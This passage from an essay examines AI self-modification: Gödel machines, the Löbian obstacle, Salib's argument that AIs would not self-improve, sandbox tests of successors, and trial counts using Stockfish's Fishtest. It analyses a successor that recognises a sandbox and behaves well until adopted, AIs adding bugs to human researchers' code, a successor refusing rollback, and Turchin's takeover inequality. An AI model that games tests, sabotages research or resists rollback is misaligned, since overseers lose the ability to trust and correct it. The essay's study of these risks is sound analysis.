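3. The searcher writes a candidate replacement program and looks for a proof of a "target theorem", namely that switching to the candidate at a stated time has higher expected utility than not switching.
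4. If it finds a proof, the machine checks that the stated time has not already passed.
5. It then hands control to the replacement, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

"Not switching" in the third step means the machine continues to run its present program, which includes the search for better replacements, so the comparison has to include the time that further search would take. Suppose the chess robot has found a routine that would add 50 wins a year, but installing it would delete the searcher, and another year of searching would produce a routine that adds 60. With 20 years left, switching now brings 1,000 extra wins and waiting brings 19 × 60 = 1,140, so the robot should wait. With five years left, the figures are 250 and 240, so it should switch now.

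Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost directly. If the axioms are consistent and the machine has proved a target theorem, switching has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce any alternative. The proof must also account for later rewrites, since the replacement may modify itself. Schmidhuber considered this one of the main attractions of the design, because a single proof covers the change, later changes, and changes to how the machine makes changes.

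He called these rewrites "globally optimal", but only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever prove a target theorem, and consistent axioms can still be false. It also doesn't show that the initial search is worth the time it takes. The designers decide how much time the searcher gets at the start, and the machine can change that share only after proving that a different share would be better.

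The search could take a very long time. Schmidhuber's suggested method tries many proof-writing programs in turn and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time. The search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the right program would need by itself, but the constant can be enormous. If the right program is 40 bits long and each extra bit halves a program's share, the search could take about a trillion times as long as that program alone.

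Schmidhuber preferred proof to trial because, when an agent's goal concerns its whole future, directly testing a single program would "consume the entire life" of the agent. The chess robot would have to play for 20 years to see how a routine performs over 20 years. A proof can be hard to find, but a machine can check it quickly. He still allowed some trials. One of the searcher's instructions records part of the machine's observed state as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

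### Useful changes without a proof

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as long as a program could list the axioms. The machine has to ignore a useful change if it is impossible to prove that the change is useful, or if the proof is too long to find in time. Schmidhuber replied that humans cannot do much with such changes either. This is hard to accept, since engineers often adopt software because it did well in tests, without proof that it is better.

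He could answer that the target theorem concerns expected utility. The machine might record the test results and prove that, given them, adopting the routine has the higher expected utility. But it would then rely on a trial and on an axiom about how well trials predict later performance.

Some improvements should have short proofs. Schmidhuber's example was a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine only needs to determine whether switching has higher utility than not switching, not the exact utility of either, and installing the change takes negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime.

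The lack of proofs for other useful changes matters more when the available trials are good. In the chess robot's original numbers, one candidate routine in ten is good, and a bad one loses ten times as much as a good one gains. Suppose the proof searcher never passes a bad routine but finds proofs for only one good routine in ten, so *f* = 0 and *s* = 0.1. Examining a candidate is then worth 10 wins, before subtracting the resources the search uses. A trial with *s* = 0.9 was worth 81 wins if its false pass rate was 0.001, and nothing if the rate was 0.01. If both methods use the same resources, the robot should prefer proof only if the trial's false pass rate is above about 0.009. The self-improving programs that choose new versions by benchmark scores rewrite themselves, as Schmidhuber proposed, but don't require a proof.

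### The Löbian obstacle

Proof becomes harder when the successor will also act on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve others, like repeating floor tiles. The most straightforward way to formalise such agents ran into a difficulty that the paper calls the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

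Suppose that the robot acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that an action is good by its utility function. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs faster. The robot cannot list the successor's moves in advance, since it would have little use for a faster successor if it could. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved from *T* that the action is good.
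2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore, any action the successor takes will be good.

The robot can establish the first statement by examining the successor's code, but it cannot prove the second from *T*. If it could prove, for example, "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could conclude that *T* does not prove 0 = 1, since 0 = 1 is false, and therefore that *T* is consistent. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

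Löb's theorem extends this to every statement. *T* can prove "if *T* proves *X*, then *X*" only if *T* already proves *X*. The robot could therefore trust the successor's proof that a particular action is good only if the robot could prove the same thing from the same axioms, which is the work the successor was supposed to do.

The robot could get around the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, which the robot's own axioms may be strong enough to prove sound. But the successor could then approve only an agent with still weaker axioms. If the robot starts with enough axioms for ten such steps, the tenth successor cannot approve another. Refusing to build successors doesn't solve the problem either, since it is just as hard for the robot to prove that its own future decisions will be good.

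This seems to affect the Gödel machine too, because a target theorem must account for the rewrites the replacement will make when it finds its own proofs. Even in Schmidhuber's example, a faster proof searcher makes later rewrites happen sooner, which is an improvement only if those rewrites are good. The machine could avoid the difficulty by making changes whose benefits do not depend on later proofs, such as a faster routine for listing legal chess moves.

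### Attempts to get past it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, although they considered the underlying puzzles only partly resolved. One method uses a number whose value is left unspecified. If the agent's axioms prove that a plan is safe for that many steps, the agent may conclude that the plan is safe for one step fewer. Each generation loses a step, but because the starting number is unspecified, all the generations can use the same axioms.

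The agent could use a cruder method and approve any successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms, without trying to show that the successor's actions will be good. But that would prevent later generations from improving their axioms, and the agent would be assuming that its proof system is sound.

Another approach is to have agents reason with probabilities. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for such agents, though he did not prove that they could trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched some results of that kind in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times.

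In the simplest theorem by Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses its entire policy before it observes anything, and its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They were dissatisfied with this result because the agent settles every decision in one calculation and so has no later reasoning to trust.

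Another of their theorems concerns an agent that chooses each action when the time comes. It knows the rule it will use for later choices, but not what those choices will be. The theorem needs strong assumptions. For example, each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must not underestimate how good its later choices will be. Demski and colleagues compared the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also pointed out that the theorem relies on the agent reasoning extensively about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano and others had proposed a consistent framework for such reasoning in 2013, but no computer could feasibly carry it out.

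They expected that even a more realistic theorem would have to limit self-modification, particularly for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn whether a permanent change was good, because some of the consequences are always still to come. In Omohundro's argument, self-modification is so valuable because it is permanent, but its permanence also makes it hard to evaluate from experience.

Three papers from 2026 describe related limits. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* accepts that a system cannot fully certify its successor and proposes approximate trust over a bounded period instead. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, no general procedure can decide whether a safety certificate will survive a self-modification. The system would need a new certificate after each change, and the modified version would already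 be acting while somebody prepared the certificate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* applies classical limits on computation to comparing an agent with a proposed modification, and describes the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate".

Results like these rule out a method that works for every possible program, but an agent could restrict itself to successors whose design makes them easy to check. Schmidhuber made a similar reply about undecidability, pointing out that the classical theorems concern infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

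### A proof about a model

A proof's main advantage is that it covers every case the agent's model allows. A proof that Omohundro's parallel program never fails would have to cover every order in which its processes could act, including the rare one that exposed the race condition. The proof could also cover 20 years of use as easily as a week.

However, a proof cannot guarantee that the agent's model fits the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) pointed out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent's models have to fit inside the environment that contains the agent, so they cannot represent everything in detail. The agent's own hardware can also make mistakes. Schmidhuber recognised this, and suggested that a realistic Gödel machine would treat its theorems as true with some probability. Hibbard went further and concluded that there is "no provable constraint" on an agent's future behaviour, because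 the agent has to run in a physical universe whose laws are not fully known. He is right if a proof has to be certain, but a proof from well-tested assumptions may still be more reliable than any trial the agent could practically run.

How reliable the assumptions need to be depends on the stakes. If the robot's proofs identify only one good routine in ten, its false pass rate has to be below about 0.0011 for the method to be worth using. If an error in its model would let half of the bad routines through, the chance that the model contains such an error can be at most about one in 450. Finding more proofs from the same axioms would not reduce that chance, but playing some games on the real hardware against real opponents might reveal the error.

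## The case that a cautious agent would decline to change

Declining a change is worth 0 under the rule for deciding whether to test, and an agent with poor tests and few proofs will often find no option worth more. The chess robot was in that position when its false pass rate was 0.1. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) argued that most AIs capable of redesigning themselves would be in the same position and would therefore leave themselves unchanged. Salib circulated the argument as a working paper in May 2023, and the website Lawfare published it a year later.

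Salib starts from the standard case that advanced AI threatens humans. According to that case, a highly capable system can have almost any goals, will tend to seek resources and protect itself whatever those goals are, and is hard to align with the goals its maker intends. None of these premises depends on who the maker is. An AI that builds a more capable AI therefore faces the same danger as humans who build one, and if it understands the danger, it has the same reason to stop. Salib writes that such an AI would "fear" its successor, meaning only that it would act as if it did.

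Omohundro predicted that agents would improve their abilities and keep their goals. Salib agrees that an agent would judge a successor by the agent's current goals, but he doubts that the agent could become much more capable without putting those goals at risk.

### What copying a goal leaves out

Omohundro's chess robot has an explicit utility function, so it could apparently install the same function in its successor. Salib considered a paperclip-making AI that tries something similar. Its engineers trained it with an objective function, which scores a system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system to score higher. The AI can copy that function exactly and use it to train a more capable successor.

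If the objective function counts only the paperclips that the AI itself makes, a successor with the same function will count only its own. The two machines will then compete for the same metal, and the successor is the stronger competitor. Salib expects most objective functions to work this way, because a system learns little from rewards for paperclips that somebody else made. The same problem can arise between exact copies of an AI. If each copy of the chess robot counted only its own wins, a failed copy would no longer have a reason to accept deletion.

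The AI could avoid the competition by using a single objective function, stored in one place, to score both machines, or by retraining itself instead of building a second machine. Salib thinks either approach could still fail, because the AI may not care about its objective function at all. Training rewards any behaviour that goes along with a high score, and a system may come to pursue that behaviour for its own sake, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, natural selection favours genetic fitness, but it produced humans who value food and sex, and who kept valuing them after Darwin explained why they did.

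Suppose the AI made paperclips during training by bending metal, and learned to value bending. Its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips and score higher, but it would be a failure by the original AI's standards, and once installed it would have reason to refuse a rollback. The original AI cannot easily copy its actual goal to its successor, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in a form that is very hard to interpret.

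Salib argues that misgeneralisation is the normal result of training. Many goals correlate with a high score, so a system will probably learn an unintended one first, and each further reward then strengthens what it has learned. Concrete goals are also easier to plan for. A person deciding what to do first thing in the morning can plan around food much more easily than around the number of their descendants.

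Everitt and colleagues modelled agents that know their own utility function and what every successor would do, whereas Salib's agent may know neither. His argument is therefore more realistic for systems produced by training, but much weaker for a robot whose engineers wrote its goal into the program separately from the search routine.

### Which ability comes first

An AI would pause self-improvement only if it recognized the danger and could not yet remove it. Salib therefore considered three abilities: improving oneself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning the successor. He worked out what an AI would do under each order in which it might acquire them.

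| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves itself for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves itself without a pause |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Holds back from the start, until it can align a successor |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Holds back from the start, until it has both other abilities |
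| Alignment first, the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can |

He thinks the third row is by far the most likely, because AIs should gain easier abilities before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be good at machine-learning research. Alignment is harder still. Few of the possible capable AIs are aligned, so anyone trying to build an aligned one will probably find many ways to build unaligned ones first. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody had solved alignment when he wrote. GPT-4, then one of the leading language models, could explain the danger but did not seem very good at machine-learning research.

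Salib therefore predicted that AI progress will plateau when AIs reach roughly human-level ability, until somebody solves alignment, at least if the AIs have any say in it.

The ranking of the abilities is plausible, but it doesn't follow that an agent would pause. An agent can understand a risk and still take it, as humans do when they build more capable AI. To show that an agent would decline to change, one has to compare its potential gains and losses.

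### An economy of paperclip makers

An earlier economic model, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017), does make a comparison of this kind. In the model, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns, and a paperclip-making AI starts with no power. Gans assumed that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in accumulating it. Such a helper would put all its resources into becoming more powerful, and the paperclip AI could not get anything back because the helper would be stronger. The paperclip AI therefore leaves the helper off, since it would make no paperclips after switching it on but can make some without it.

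The paperclip AI would still switch on a research AI that might discover how to make paperclips from wood but could not seize anything from the paperclip AI. So Gans predicts that an agent will refuse only improvements that would let the improved AI overpower it. In the economy he models, the chess robot would accept help with its search routine but refuse help with capturing other people's computers.

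Salib praised the model but disputed two of its assumptions: that an AI can improve only by creating narrower AIs that specialise in power, and that it cannot solve the alignment problem. Gans had discussed both. He argued that a helper designed to hand its resources over to the paperclip AI and then stop could never be certain that its job was finished, so it might keep running and accumulating power. He was less confident about the other assumption. He wrote that he could not settle in that paper whether an AI that reprograms itself can commit the AI it becomes to its original goals. If it can, it doesn't need a separate helper, and his result no longer holds. Misgeneralisation gives some reason to think that an AI often can't make that commitment.

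### Comparing the chances

Turchin gave a simple inequality for weighing such risks and credited a more detailed version to Shulman. He wrote it for an AI that is trying to take over from humans, but it applies to any goal an agent either reaches or fails to reach. The agent should decline to improve itself if

chance of success unmodified > chance of success once improved × chance that improvement goes well

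Turchin counts an improvement as successful if the agent does not destroy itself. To cover Salib's argument, success must also require that the successor have the same goals. The inequality counts every other result as a complete failure. This is harsh, because a successor with slightly different goals might still do some of what the original wanted.

Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of success as it is and would have a 0.9 chance once improved, but an attempted improvement works only half the time and leaves no chance of success when it fails. Changing then gives the agent a 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 chance of success, so it should decline. If testing raised the chance that the improvement works to 0.7, changing would give a 0.63 chance of success, and the agent should adopt a successor that passed.

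The test doesn't have to be very good to do this. Under the earlier rule, a good change gains the agent 0.4 and a bad one loses it 0.5. If the test passes nine in ten good successors, a false pass rate of about 0.39 is low enough to raise the last factor to 0.7, and any rate below 0.72 reverses the verdict. The chess robot needed a rate below 0.01 because its good candidates were rarer and its bad ones did more damage. Because this agent can stay as it is whenever a candidate fails, a test with a false pass rate of 0.39 raises its overall chance of success from 0.5 to about 0.58, before accounting for the resources the test uses.

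Whether an agent should accept a change depends as much on its current chance of success as on the danger of the change. If that chance is already 0.95, no test result could justify a change that offers at most 0.9. If it is 0.4, the agent should adopt the change without testing it.

### Trying the successor in a sandbox

Salib doesn't consider testing the successor in a sandbox first; his AI either creates the successor or doesn't. Using Shulman and Sotala's method, the paperclip AI could put a new version in a sandbox with a bending machine and a casting machine, and delete that version if it chose to cast. The AI wouldn't have to interpret the successor's parameters if the successor's behaviour revealed its goals.

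An experiment that Salib cites as evidence of misgeneralisation also shows how a trial can detect it. Researchers trained an AI to open locked chests with keys and rewarded it only for the chests it opened. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. A trial with a shortage of keys, as in training, would have missed this. An agent testing its successor might not know which features of the training to vary, but it could try many.

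The agent also has an advantage over human testers, since it can put an unmodified copy of itself in the same situation and compare the copy's behavior with the modified version's. It could do this even if it could not describe its own goals. It would need to interpret any differences carefully, though, because a better successor ought to do some things differently.

The AI that collected keys had no reason to hide what it valued, but a more capable successor might. If it values casting, recognises the sandbox, and knows that the agent will delete it for casting, its best strategy is to bend metal until the agent adopts it. In 2026, AI developers reported signs that some of their models could tell when they were being evaluated. Recognising the test does no harm if the successor has the right goals, since it would pass honestly. But if successors with the wrong goals also behave perfectly,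 passing gives the agent no evidence about which kind it has.

The earlier agent, with a 0.5 chance of success, might run a trial that catches every bad successor that fails to recognise the test. Bad successors that do recognise it pass nine times in ten, as often as good ones. If half of the bad successors recognise the test, about two-thirds of the successors that pass are good. The agent's chance of success after adopting one is then 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.6, so it should go ahead. If all the bad successors recognise the test, the chance falls back to 0.45 and the agent should decline. It should decline whenever more than four in five of them recognise the test.

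The standard argument for self-modification can still hold if the agent tests its successors in a sandbox, even when some of them recognise the test. But a sandbox becomes less useful as the improvements get larger. Turchin observed that a big gain in intelligence would show up very quickly in a test but would make the successor harder to control. It would presumably also make the successor better at recognising the test. An agent might therefore prefer a series of small improvements, each tested by a version nearly as capable as its successor, although small changes in the agent's goals could then add up.

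### Changes that put goals at little risk

Even an agent that cannot usefully test a change first might have little reason to refuse some improvements, such as faster hardware. Salib called this a limited and relatively low-risk kind of self-improvement, but he cautioned that the AI might have to build something as conspicuous as a semiconductor factory, which would give humans a chance to stop it. He also cautioned that speed might change what the AI cares about. A whole brain emulation running very fast would find the physical world extremely slow, and would have reason to spend its time differently from the person it was modelled on.

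The second reservation seems weak for modest gains in speed. A chess robot that can search one move further ahead will choose different moves, but it will still choose them to win. Salib's argument depends on the successor's goals changing, and different behaviour does not show that they have. An agent could also adopt any change it can prove safe. If improvements like these can take an agent well beyond human level, there may still be a plateau, but it will come later than he predicts.

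Simple goals may also be easier to preserve than complicated ones, because it is probably easier to check that a successor still tries to win at chess than that it still has sound views about human welfare. If so, caution would mainly hold back agents with complicated goals, including any that shared human values, while an agent that only wanted to make paperclips would go ahead and modify itself. But it is unclear how much simplicity helps, because a system trained on a simple task might not have a simple goal. Salib points out that the goals an AI learns in training are unlikely to look coherent to humans.

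Competition could push an agent into a change that it would otherwise refuse. If rivals improve themselves, the agent's chance of succeeding without modification falls. In the numerical example, a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 is enough to make an untested improvement worth the risk. Salib thinks such a race may be one reason humans keep developing AI despite the danger.

He argues that AIs might be better at avoiding a race. He suggests that AI development may resemble a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it can rely on the others to do the same, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. AIs might be able to reassure each other by revealing their code, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and at first there would be only a few AIs to coordinate. They might also sabotage human research, for instance by adding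 bugs to researchers' code, to stop anyone else from building a more capable system.

Salib admits that revealing code would work only if the other AI could understand the relevant parts, which may be a hard problem. This problem is closely related to the one that prevents his AI from aligning a successor. An AI that could read a rival's intentions from its code could perhaps do the same with a successor, and would then have less reason to pause. Competition also doesn't always favour radical changes. Turchin expected an AI under severe time pressure to make smaller, more predictable changes and postpone radical ones, because a new design takes time to prepare and test.

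### The forecast so far

AI has continued to improve since Salib made his forecast, and AI systems have become much better at machine-learning research. But people still direct the work and decide which systems to train and when to replace them. Salib had warned that humans might push AI to superhuman levels without help from AIs that chose to improve themselves. His forecast concerned what AIs would do if the choice were theirs, so this progress doesn't refute it.

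It doesn't support him either. If a model helps train its successor because its operators assigned it the task, we learn little about what it would otherwise choose, and it may have no lasting goals that a successor could fail to share. A fairer test would need an agent that has such goals, can retrain itself, and is free to refuse. The agent would also need to be able to try its successors in a sandbox first, since it might otherwise decline only because it couldn't test them.

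## How many trials a reliable verdict needs

Even an agent with a good sandbox has to decide how many trials to run in it. The false pass rate often depends on the number of trials, although the earlier examples treated it as fixed for each test. One game of chess gives the robot almost no evidence about whether a new routine wins slightly more often than the old one, and a thousand games will probably miss a fault that appears once in a million games.

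Turchin called testing the most time-consuming part of self-improvement. He didn't measure the other parts, but he gave two reasons to expect long tests: luck can hide a small gain, and a complex program can have many hidden ways to fail.

### Confirming a small gain

Turchin's example came from a chess programmer, S. Markov. To confirm with high confidence that a new version of a chess program plays 1% better, Turchin wrote, someone would need to run more than 10,000 games between it and the old version, which takes a home computer about a day. The new version might win 5,050 games and lose 4,950.

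That result would not confirm much. If the two versions are equally strong and there are no draws, each game is like a coin toss. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is then 50 wins in 10,000 games. A score of 5,050 is only one standard error above even, and an equally strong version would do at least that well about one time in six.

To work out how many games are enough, one has to choose two error rates. Suppose the test should pass a version that is no better only 5% of the time, and should pass one that wins 50.5% of its games 80% of the time. The number of games is

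n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.005² ≈ 62,000

The pass mark is 1.645 standard errors above an even score, because an equally good version scores that high only 5% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, the better version's average score must be 0.84 standard errors above the mark. The 0.25 is the variance of a single game, and 0.005 is the gain over an even score. Turchin's "more than 10,000" is therefore true, but the score he gave requires about six times that many games. A 10,000-game test with the same pass mark would miss the better version about three times in four. If "1% better" means 51 wins in 100, about 15,000 games are enough, which is closer to his figure.

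Because the formula squares the gain, an improvement half as large takes four times as many games to detect. The error rates matter much less. The chess robot's good routine wins 55 games in 100, which the robot could detect in about 620 games at the error rates above. The stricter test from the earlier calculations, which passes nine good routines in ten and only one bad one in a thousand, takes about 1,900 games. The robot can therefore cut the false pass rate to a fiftieth by playing about three times as many games. With a gain of half a game in 100, the same accuracy would take about 190,000 games.

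These figures assume that the two versions play each other. If each plays outside opponents, the robot has to estimate two winning rates, which takes about four times as many games in total. It might still prefer that test, since a routine that beats copies of the robot may do worse against other styles of play.

A routine that can never win is much easier to detect. A good routine would lose ten games in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts, so ten straight losses are nearly conclusive.

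### Ruling out a rare failure

A program can also win most of its games and still have a disastrous fault. Turchin pointed out that an average can hide such a fault. He compared an AI that completes ten out of ten tasks of difficulty 100 with one that completes nine out of ten tasks of difficulty 110 and fails miserably on the tenth. Their average performance is about the same, but he would trust only the first to drive a car. He added that checking that a failure is rare may take thousands or millions of tests.

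A simple calculation supports him. If a failure appears in a fraction *q* of independent trials, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. An agent that has seen no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the agent needs about three million trials without a failure. If one failure turns up, it needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

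Suppose the robot's new routine wins 55 games in 100 but might have a fault that would permanently disable the robot. Over a career of 20,000 games, the extra wins outweigh the risk only if the fault occurs less than about once in 100,000 games. To establish that, the robot would need to play about 300,000 games without the fault, 15 times as many as it will play in its career. At half a minute a game, a hundred processors could play them in about a day. If each trial took an hour, as it might for an agent that writes software, 300,000 trials would take 34 years of machine time.

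Turchin also argued that a more complex AI needs exponentially more testing, because the number of its possible internal states grows exponentially. This is true of checking every state, but the bound given by the rule of three doesn't depend on the number of states. A simple program and a complicated one both need 300,000 clean games for the same bound, provided the games are a fair sample of the ones the program will later play. Complexity makes that condition harder to meet, because a fault may depend on a combination of circumstances that no trial includes. The trials also have to be independent, so a thousand copies playing through the same game count as only one trial.

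An agent that knows what kind of error to look for can use fewer trials. A tester who scrambled the order of events in Omohundro's parallel program might have made its race condition a thousand times more common, and could then have found it with about a thousandth of the trials. But the tester would first have to suspect an error that depends on the order of events.

### Choosing among a million variants

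Testing on copies is attractive partly because an agent can guess at changes and keep whatever passes, but when good changes are very rare, most of those that pass may be bad. Suppose the agent generates a million variants, of which 100 are good, and its test passes 90% of the good ones and 0.1% of the bad ones. About 90 good variants and 1,000 bad ones pass.

The agent can then give the survivors a second test with the same pass rates. How much this helps depends on why the bad variants passed the first one:

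| Tests passed | Good variants left | Bad variants left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Two, independent | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Two, with a blind spot that lets a tenth of the bad survivors through again | 81 | 101 | 45% |
| Two, with a blind spot that lets all the bad survivors through again | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |

Nearly all variants that passed by luck will fail an independent test, but a variant that exploits a weakness in the test will pass again if the second test has the same weakness. For example, a copy that adds false wins to the robot's register will pass every test that only reads the register.

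Even a small overlap between the tests' weaknesses can spoil the result. With the gains and losses in the robot's original example, at least ten in every eleven adopted variants have to be good. Two independent tests easily meet that threshold, but two tests that share a weakness miss it if just eight of the 1,000 bad survivors exploit that weakness.

Testing in stages does save resources. Only about 1,090 variants reach the second test, so the agent could use some 900 times as many resources on each as it did in the first round without exceeding that round's total. It would do best to use them on a different kind of test, such as games against unfamiliar opponents.

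### Stopping a test early

A tester doesn't always have to play all 62,000 games. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which lets a tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester starts with two hypotheses, for instance that the new version wins 50% of its games and that it wins 50.5%. After each game, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be under the second hypothesis than under the first. A win multiplies this ratio by 1.01 and a loss by 0.99. The tester accepts the change if the ratio rises to an upper limit, rejects it if the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise plays another game.

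For the error rates used above, the limits are 16 and about 0.21. The test then takes an average of about 38,000 games if the new version's true win rate is 50.5%, and about 27,000 if it is no better than the old one. The test saves more games when the new version is clearly worse, taking an average of about 1,500 if the true win rate is 45%. This helps a lot when most candidates are bad, although a test can still run much longer than average by chance.

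The two hypotheses have to suit the size of the effect. In *sprt and margin of error*, Linscott discussed a match between two copies of the chess program Komodo, one searching eight half-moves ahead and the other seven. The test used settings borrowed from Stockfish, another chess program, and stopped only after 273 games, when the deeper searcher had 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws. That lead was more than seven times the margin usually required for 95% confidence. Linscott explained that the settings were meant for small improvements. The formula for a fixed number of games suggests that about 30 games would have been enough for a difference this large.

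### How Stockfish accepts a change

Stockfish is a free chess program and one of the strongest in the world. Its developers face the same testing problem as the chess robot and publish their results, though Stockfish is not a self-modifying agent, since people write most of the proposed changes. Volunteers lend their computers to Fishtest, a system that plays each modified version against the current one. By November 2026, Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games, using over 20,900 years of processor time.

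According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a normal change has to pass two sequential tests. In the first, each side has ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move, and in the second it has six times as long. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the short test compares the hypothesis of a 0-point gain in Elo, the chess rating scale, with that of a 2-point gain, and the long test compares 0.5 with 2.5. One Elo point is worth about one extra win in 700 games. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes how Fishtest scores games in pairs, which reduces the number of games it needs, and adjusts the Elo scale so that a test's expected length doesn't depend on how many games end in draws.

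One typical change, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026), took 89,472 short games and 95,880 long ones to test. In the short games, the new version won 23,291 and lost 22,895, a lead of fewer than 400 wins. Based on figures in Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, a short game takes about half a minute on one processor core and a long game about three minutes, so verifying this small adjustment took about 230 days of processor time. The number of games needed varies widely. A change in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) passed after 54,834 games, though at a much slower pace of play, while one from May 2025 needed 209,368.

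Requiring a change to pass both tests makes false passes very rare. A change whose true effect equals the lower of a test's two hypotheses has about a 5% chance of passing that test. Under Wald's theory, and assuming that a change has the same effect in short and long games, a worthless change passes both tests about once in 1,700 attempts, and a change that loses one point passes both about twice in a million. The tests also reject many real improvements, since a change that gains one point passes both only about one time in 11.

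The developers also have to guard against selecting lucky results. Stockfish's guidance limits programmers to four or five attempts at an idea, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. With a 5% false pass rate, a worthless idea would pass at least one of five short tests 23% of the time. The guidance also warns that counting only the changes that passed overestimates the gains. The May 2025 change, recorded in the Open Chess forum thread *Stockfish*, appeared to gain 3.38 points in its short test but only 1.18 in the long one. The slower games may explain some of this drop, but luck in the short test probably explains some too.

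Testing also tends to get harder as a program improves. Chessprogramming Wiki suggests comparing 0 with 5 points for engines in the top 200, but 0 with 3 for those in the top 30. Since the number of games grows with the inverse square of the gap, a test with Stockfish's 2-point gap takes about six times as many games as one with a 5-point gap. An agent would likewise need more trials to verify each successive improvement unless it kept finding large ones.

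### When a change helps one ability and harms another

Chess programmers at least agree on what to count. Yampolskiy wrote in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that "no change is strictly an improvement", because every gain in one area brings a loss in another. He asked how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker.

This is too strong as a universal rule. A routine that returns the same answers faster and with less memory can be better in every way that matters to the agent. The agent's utility function also settles some comparisons, since a robot that values only chess wins has no reason to care about poker. But an agent can't weigh a loss it hasn't noticed, and an agent that uses many abilities has many to check for losses.

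Suppose an agent checks 20 abilities after each modification, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. If the tests are independent, even a harmless change will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. To reduce the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% without missing more real losses, the agent needs about twice as many trials for each ability. The full set then takes about 43 times as many trials as the original test of one ability.

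Even within chess, a single change can have mixed results. *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (Next Chess Move, 2025) describes a change that increased the number of test positions in which Stockfish found checkmate from 3,337 to 3,437, out of 6,554. The change passed the short test over 134,144 games but then failed the long one.

Small losses can also build up. Yampolskiy worried that errors too slight to affect performance would accumulate over many generations until the system broke down or began to misjudge its successors. Stockfish's rules for removing code show how this could start. A simplification has to pass tests that compare a loss of 1.75 points with a gain of 0.25, so one that loses 0.75 points has an even chance of passing each test. Twenty such losses would add up to 15 points. The developers can catch this by playing the current version against an old release, because the combined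 loss is much easier to detect than any single one. This comparison can detect lost playing strength, but not an error that has no effect until several others are present.

### Which changes are cheap to verify

A change takes little testing to verify if its effect is large, appears in most trials, and is easy to measure. Many small changes can add up to a large effect. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, was up to 44 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, according to the Stockfish project. A 44-point gain means a score of about 56%. By the formula, fewer than 400 games should be enough to confirm it, although a single change often takes more than 100,000. An agent can't avoid testing single changes by installing a large untested batch, because if most of the changes are bad, the batch will be bad too. But it can use one short test to check that a series of accepted changes has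 produced a real gain.

An agent can also save many trials by measuring something closer to the change itself. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026) records a change that made Stockfish about 1% faster on one type of processor, 0.5% faster on another, and no faster on a third, without altering how it chose its moves. The change took 480,448 short games to pass. In an example from Stockfish's guide, five runs of a four-second benchmark measure the program's running time to within about 0.1%. Because the developers already know that a faster search wins more games, they can verify a simple speed-up without playing any, though they still want to see it on several machines.

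A new way of learning or planning offers no such shortcut. It might help slightly with most tasks, make a few others worse that the agent doesn't think to test, and fail disastrously once in 100,000 uses. The agent might confirm the average gain with tens of thousands of trials and still need hundreds of thousands more to check for such a rare failure.

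## Whether a bad change can be undone

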